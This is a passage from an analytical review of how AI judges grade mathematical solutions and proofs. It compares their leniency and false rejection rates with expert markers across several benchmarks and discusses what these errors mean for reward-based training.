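Cen and Sonkar instead tried to improve the tutoring by training Gemma on about 640 example conversations. In these, the tutor first supports the student's method and later introduces a faster one. When Gemma asked first, its support rose from 51% to 61% for students with sound reasoning and from 42% to 60% for students with flawed reasoning. Adding a list of the three solutions to the training conversations and the tutor's instructions did not clearly increase support further, but made Gemma much more likely to suggest a faster method once the student had finished.

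## AI judges compared with expert markers and across model families

AI reviewers of code reject many correct programs, but AI judges of mathematical work are more often too lenient. Compared with expert markers, most of these judges award too many points or pass too many faulty proofs. Their leniency varies widely between models, even within one family. In none of these comparisons did researchers sort correct solutions by how common their method is, so none measures conformity bias directly.

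### Real exam answers

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school exam answers for *RealMath-Eval*, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and conic sections. Software transcribed the handwriting and translated it into English. Four AI judges received the problem, a reference solution with points for each step, and the student's answer, and had to reason before giving a score. For comparison, language models of varying ability wrote another 224 answers in the role of a student. Human experts marked both sets.

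The table shows the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the judge's score and the expert's) and how often the two scores differed by at least two points.

| Judge | Squared error, students | Squared error, models | Two or more points off, students | Two or more points off, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 28.7% | 12.8% |
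| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

The abstract gives Gemini 3 Pro's error on model-written answers as 1.17, not 1.24. Either way, it marked them much more accurately than students' work, as did GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked both poorly, and the small difference between its two errors could be due to chance. A second human marker who checked 50 of the student answers had a squared error of 0.18 and was never two points off, so an ambiguous marking scheme can't explain the judges' errors.

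Squared error doesn't show whether a judge was too harsh or too lenient, but the examples suggest leniency. In all four cases that Mao and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini 3 Pro gave more points than the expert did. In the worst case, it gave 11 out of 14 where the expert gave 2. That student had replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x. Gemini identified the mistake but still gave credit for the later steps that depended on it.

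Mao and colleagues also sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini was at least two points off. In 26 the disagreement was about how heavily to penalize an error, in 20 about gaps in the logic, and in 18 about skipped steps or nonstandard presentation. They had another category for valid methods missing from the marking scheme, but put no answers in it.

#### An alternative method marked down by the expert

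One of the four detailed cases arguably belongs in that empty category. A sequence starts with a₁ = t and follows the rule aₙ₊₁ = 3Sₙ + 1, where Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms. The student has to find the value of t that makes the sequence geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio q. The student turned the rule into Sₙ₊₁ = 4Sₙ + 1, substituted the formula for the sum of a geometric sequence, and reached

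4a₁(1 − qⁿ) + (1 − q) = a₁(1 − qⁿ⁺¹).

The student then wrote, correctly, that solving this gives 1. The equation must hold for every n, so the terms containing qⁿ give q = 4, and the remaining terms give a₁ = 1. The student left out this working and did not rule out q = 1, for which the sum formula fails.

Gemini called the solution a valid alternative method and gave it all 7 points for this part of the question, while the expert gave it 1. Mao and colleagues present the case as a judge mistaking a fragment for a complete argument. A strict marker could reasonably take off points for the missing steps, but 1 out of 7 seems low for a sound method with the right answer. The expert, rather than Gemini, may have held the student to the expected method here, so an expert's score is not always a safe standard for unusual work.

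#### Predictability of students' errors

Mao and colleagues suggest that the judges struggled because students' reasoning is less predictable to a language model. In passages that had lost points, perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, was 90 for students and 17 for models when measured with Qwen3-8B, and 25 and 11 with Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the idea that unfamiliar text is harder to judge, but transcription and translation may also have made the students' text less predictable. The measurement also excludes fully correct solutions, the ones that matter for false rejection.

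They then rewrote 72 badly misjudged answers in textbook style without changing the reasoning, and 89% were still misjudged by at least two points. They conclude that style is not the main problem. But the same kind of rewriting raised the perplexity of the faulty passages from 90 to 261 on Qwen3-8B, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the students' text became more predictable.

### Olympiad proofs

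The table, based on the study of proof grading by Ma and colleagues, shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the experts' on a seven-point scale, depending on what the judge received besides the proof.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
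| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, all six judges marked too generously. Giving them the marking scheme reduced this far more than giving them the reference solution did, but it made o3 and GPT-5 slightly too harsh.

The low quality of the proofs explains part of the leniency. Even the best of the three models that wrote them scored 6 or 7 on fewer than 30% of the problems. Any error in grading a proof that deserves 0 makes the score too high, so even a judge that guessed would look lenient on this collection.

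The average also hides errors in opposite directions. On proofs that the experts scored from 0 to 2, o3 without help gave 1.7 points too many. On proofs that they scored from 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer than it did with both the reference and the marking scheme.

ProofGrader, the best version of the judge, gives o3 both kinds of help and takes the median of five scores. It scored 12.2% of proofs more than one point below the experts, 10.8% more than one point above them, and 77.7% within one point. These percentages add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of all 435 proofs, which means about 53 proofs were scored too low and 47 too high.

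Ma and colleagues also inspected 50 proofs on which at least two of the five scores were two or more points off. When ProofGrader was too generous, the proof often had the structure that the marking scheme expected, or used an impressive technique, but its central claim was false. When it was too harsh, it had penalized an abandoned false start, counted one flaw twice, or demanded justification for trivial steps. Ma and colleagues do not list rejecting a valid proof because of its method among these errors. Demands to justify trivial steps may still affect unusual proofs more, because the marking scheme does not show which of their steps are routine.

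The marking schemes can also favor the expected method. A language model wrote them, and the experts who reviewed early versions complained that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For one competition problem, the official scheme gave points for any argument that proved a weaker version of the result, while the model's scheme gave points for steps in the official proof. An incomplete proof by another method could lose points under such a scheme even if the judge followed the scheme perfectly.

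### University proofs

In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Seven models then judged all the proofs, so the researchers could separate a judge's leniency from the quality of the work. One of the seven, Gemini 3 Pro, had also written some of the proofs. The judges were measured against 48 experts, who were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

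The table gives the results for three judges. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False acceptances among faulty proofs | False rejections among correct proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

The two approximate figures follow from

pass rate = 0.677 × (1 − false rejection rate) + 0.323 × false acceptance rate,

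which also reproduces DeepSeek-V3's pass rate from its two published error rates.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because its errors offset each other. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would wrongly pass about 128 and wrongly fail about 83. It also had the highest false rejection rate of the seven judges, so a pass rate close to the experts' does not guarantee that a judge marks correct work fairly.

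According to the plain-language summary of *QEDBench*, many judges reward proofs that look polished but contain serious mistakes. Some evidence supports this, as Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to favor proofs with more mathematical typesetting. But the correlations (0.17 and 0.16) would each account for less than 3% of the variation.

#### Harsher marking in complex analysis

The direction of the errors depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's average was 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's was 0.15 below.

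Gonzalez and colleagues think that the experts accepted complex analysis solutions that skipped routine steps, while the judges required those steps to be written out. They suggest that two judges were slightly too harsh on algorithms because they penalized correct pseudocode that departed from familiar templates. That would be conformity bias, but Gonzalez and colleagues did not test this explanation.

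The results for complex analysis suggest that unfamiliar methods are not the main cause of harsh marking. If they were, one would expect more of it in combinatorics than in complex analysis. Gonzalez and colleagues say that combinatorics often requires a new construction, while proofs in complex analysis often follow a standard recipe.

Another possible explanation is the share of correct proofs in each subject. The models that wrote the proofs did very well in complex analysis, so most of the mistakes a judge could make there were false rejections. In combinatorics, one of those models passed only 9% of the time and another 27%, so judges had far more chances to accept a wrong proof. Separate false rejection rates for each subject would show whether the judges applied a harsher standard in complex analysis.

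### General models and process reward models

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared process reward models, which specialize in checking steps, with general language models on 3,595 solutions from nine areas of science and logic. About half the solutions were correct. Each model had to find the first wrong step or report that there was none.

Based only on faulty solutions, Sun and colleagues conclude that general models are more likely to flag errors that don't exist, while process reward models are more likely to miss real ones. On average, the four best general models flagged a valid step before the first real error in 28.6% of these solutions, compared with 22.7% for the four best process reward models. The general models missed the first error in 26.6% of the solutions, compared with 52.7% for the process reward models.

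The detailed results for correct solutions lead to a different conclusion. The false rejection rates below are averages over the nine areas, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Correct solutions rejected | Valid step flagged too early in faulty solutions | First error missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.5% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.9% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
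| GPT-5.5 | 30.8% | 41.7% | 18.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 34.7% | 22.4% | 35.8% |
| **Process reward models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 17.8% | 16.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | 32.9% | 20.4% | 58.5% |
| VersaPRM | 50.2% | 19.6% | 54.4% |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 51.0% | 34.4% | 41.2% |

The general models rejected an average of 27% of the entirely correct solutions, and the process reward models rejected 38%. The general models had a higher rate of early flags in faulty solutions, but mainly because of GPT-5.5. The other three general models flagged early at an average rate of 24.2%, close to the rate for the process reward models.

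The results don't suggest that all general models err in the same direction. Llama 3.3 70B rejected only 11% of correct solutions, but it found the first error in only 13% of faulty ones. Gemma 3 12B rejected 68% of correct solutions, while the larger Gemma 3 27B rejected 39%. Two models from the same family can therefore differ more than two from different companies.

These models answered with extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised GPT-5.5's combined score for correct and faulty solutions from 50.1 to 58.9 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 63.8 to 64.4. The combined score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false rejections.

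### Judging solutions from other families

Lu and colleagues, who found that strong models are more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, also measured how useful each judge would be for filtering solutions. Imagine that a model keeps solving a problem until the judge accepts an answer. With unlimited attempts, the share of correct final answers equals the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The benefit of the judge is

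verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the solving model.

In tests with up to ten attempts per problem, this formula predicted the real improvement well.

The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, larger for solutions from their own family, and usually largest for solutions from other families. It was also smaller when the solving model's solutions were more similar to the judge's. Lu and colleagues conclude that models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

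A judge can show a larger gain on dissimilar solutions and still treat them unfairly. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems correctly. One judge accepts 95% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones, so 78% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 18 points over the original 60%. A stricter judge accepts only 70% of the correct solutions and 15% of the wrong ones, which raises the precision to 87.5% and the gain to 27.5 points. The stricter judge is more useful as a filter because the model can try again after a rejection, but it wrongly rejects six times as many correct solutions, which matters for a pupil who has only one solution to submit.

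These results are therefore compatible with conformity bias. A judge that tended to reject solutions unlike its own would catch more errors in solutions from other families, but could also reject more correct ones. Comparing false rejection rates for similar and dissimilar solutions to the same problems would test this. Lu and colleagues found that false rejections became less common as models grew larger, while false acceptances often increased.

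Other evidence on family preference is mixed. In the proof-grading study by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, DeepSeek-R1's 0.45 too high and o3's 0.09 too low. But DeepSeek-R1 and o3 also overrated Gemini's proofs, by 0.96 and 0.31 points, so these proofs may have had errors that were hard to see. Unlike Gemini, o3 scored its own proofs too low, by 0.37 points. Gonzalez and colleagues controlled for proof quality and judge strictness and found family effects between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, which are too small to matter much.

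### Leniency overall and harshness toward unusual methods

Published error rates for AI judges vary too widely to be summarized by a single figure. False rejection rates ran from about 2% to 12% for the three QEDBench judges above, from 11% to 68% among the general models in LSR-Ben, and from 5% to 46% in the notation audit that Gupta and Joshi report. False acceptance rates for the QEDBench judges ran from 38% to 75%. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which judges recognized more than 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

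A judge's average leniency can hide harsh treatment of correct solutions that use an alternative method. Suppose a judge receives 1,000 solutions, of which 450 are correct and conventional, 50 are correct but use an alternative method, and 500 are faulty. It rejects 2% of the correct conventional solutions and 20% of the correct alternative ones, and accepts 40% of the faulty ones. With 200 false acceptances and only 19 false rejections, it looks far too lenient. But it is ten times as likely to reject a correct alternative solution as a correct conventional one.

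This could happen if the judge scores solutions by how convincing they seem, accepts those above a threshold, and gives unusual methods lower scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with correct conventional solutions averaging 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold and faulty conventional ones averaging at the threshold. The judge then rejects 7% of the correct solutions and accepts half of the faulty ones. If an unusual method lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the judge rejects 16% of the correct solutions and accepts 31% of the faulty ones.

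In this example, with equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions, the judge is 77% accurate on unusual methods and 72% accurate on standard ones. A judge can be more accurate overall on unusual methods while wrongly rejecting more of the correct solutions that use them. A greater tendency to reject unusual solutions therefore probably doesn't by itself explain the lower accuracy on alternative solutions in the paired experiment by Li and colleagues.

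The proofs in QEDBench would allow a test of conformity bias in lenient judges. The experts passed more than 900 of them, and all seven judges have already scored them. The test would require labeling each correct proof by whether it follows the reference solution's method, then comparing the judges' false rejection rates for the two groups within each problem.

### Effects on training

When a judge's verdict serves as a reward, both kinds of mistake weaken what a model can learn. If correct work earns 1 point and rejected work earns 0, the average advantage of a correct solution over a faulty one is

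(1 − false rejection rate) − false acceptance rate.

A perfect judge has an advantage of 1. At the rates in the QEDBench table, the advantage would be about 0.53 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.48 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.23 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick rejects the fewest correct proofs of the three but has the lowest advantage because it accepts so many faulty ones.

False rejections do the most harm on hard problems. Many training methods have the model attempt a problem several times and reward each attempt relative to their average score. If only one of eight attempts is correct and the judge rejects all eight, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

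TinyV, the 2025 study of wrongly rejected answers, found that these rejections slow training. It used a small language model to check answers rejected by a rule-based program and restore the reward for correct ones, which made training faster and improved the trained models' results. However, most of the rejected answers differed from the answer key in notation, wording or format, so the study shows the harm from false rejections in general, not the effect of penalizing unusual methods.

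Rejections that depend on the method could instead reduce the variety of methods a model uses over many rounds of training. If a judge rewards 98% of correct conventional solutions but only 80% of correct alternative ones, a model that can produce both earns more reward on average from the conventional method, even when the other works equally well. A training experiment would have to confirm this prediction.

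In an extreme case, faulty work could even earn a higher average reward than correct work. In Mazdarani and Toxtli's experiment with linear equations, GPT-OSS 20B accepted 24.4% of valid unusual solutions and 28.3% of faulty unusual ones that ended in a wrong answer. By the formula above, a correct unusual solution would have an advantage of −0.04, so training on those verdicts would slightly encourage the errors. Checking the final answer would remove this particular problem.

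A judge's mistakes do less harm when it chooses among finished solutions than when a model is trained on each of its verdicts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different judges to pick the best one. The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs and 2.48 for those chosen by a judge that only labeled proofs correct or incorrect. If such a judge wrongly rejects one good proof, another may still be available. But if it consistently marks down unusual methods, the chosen proofs will tend to be conventional, and any model trained on them will be trained on fewer alternative methods.
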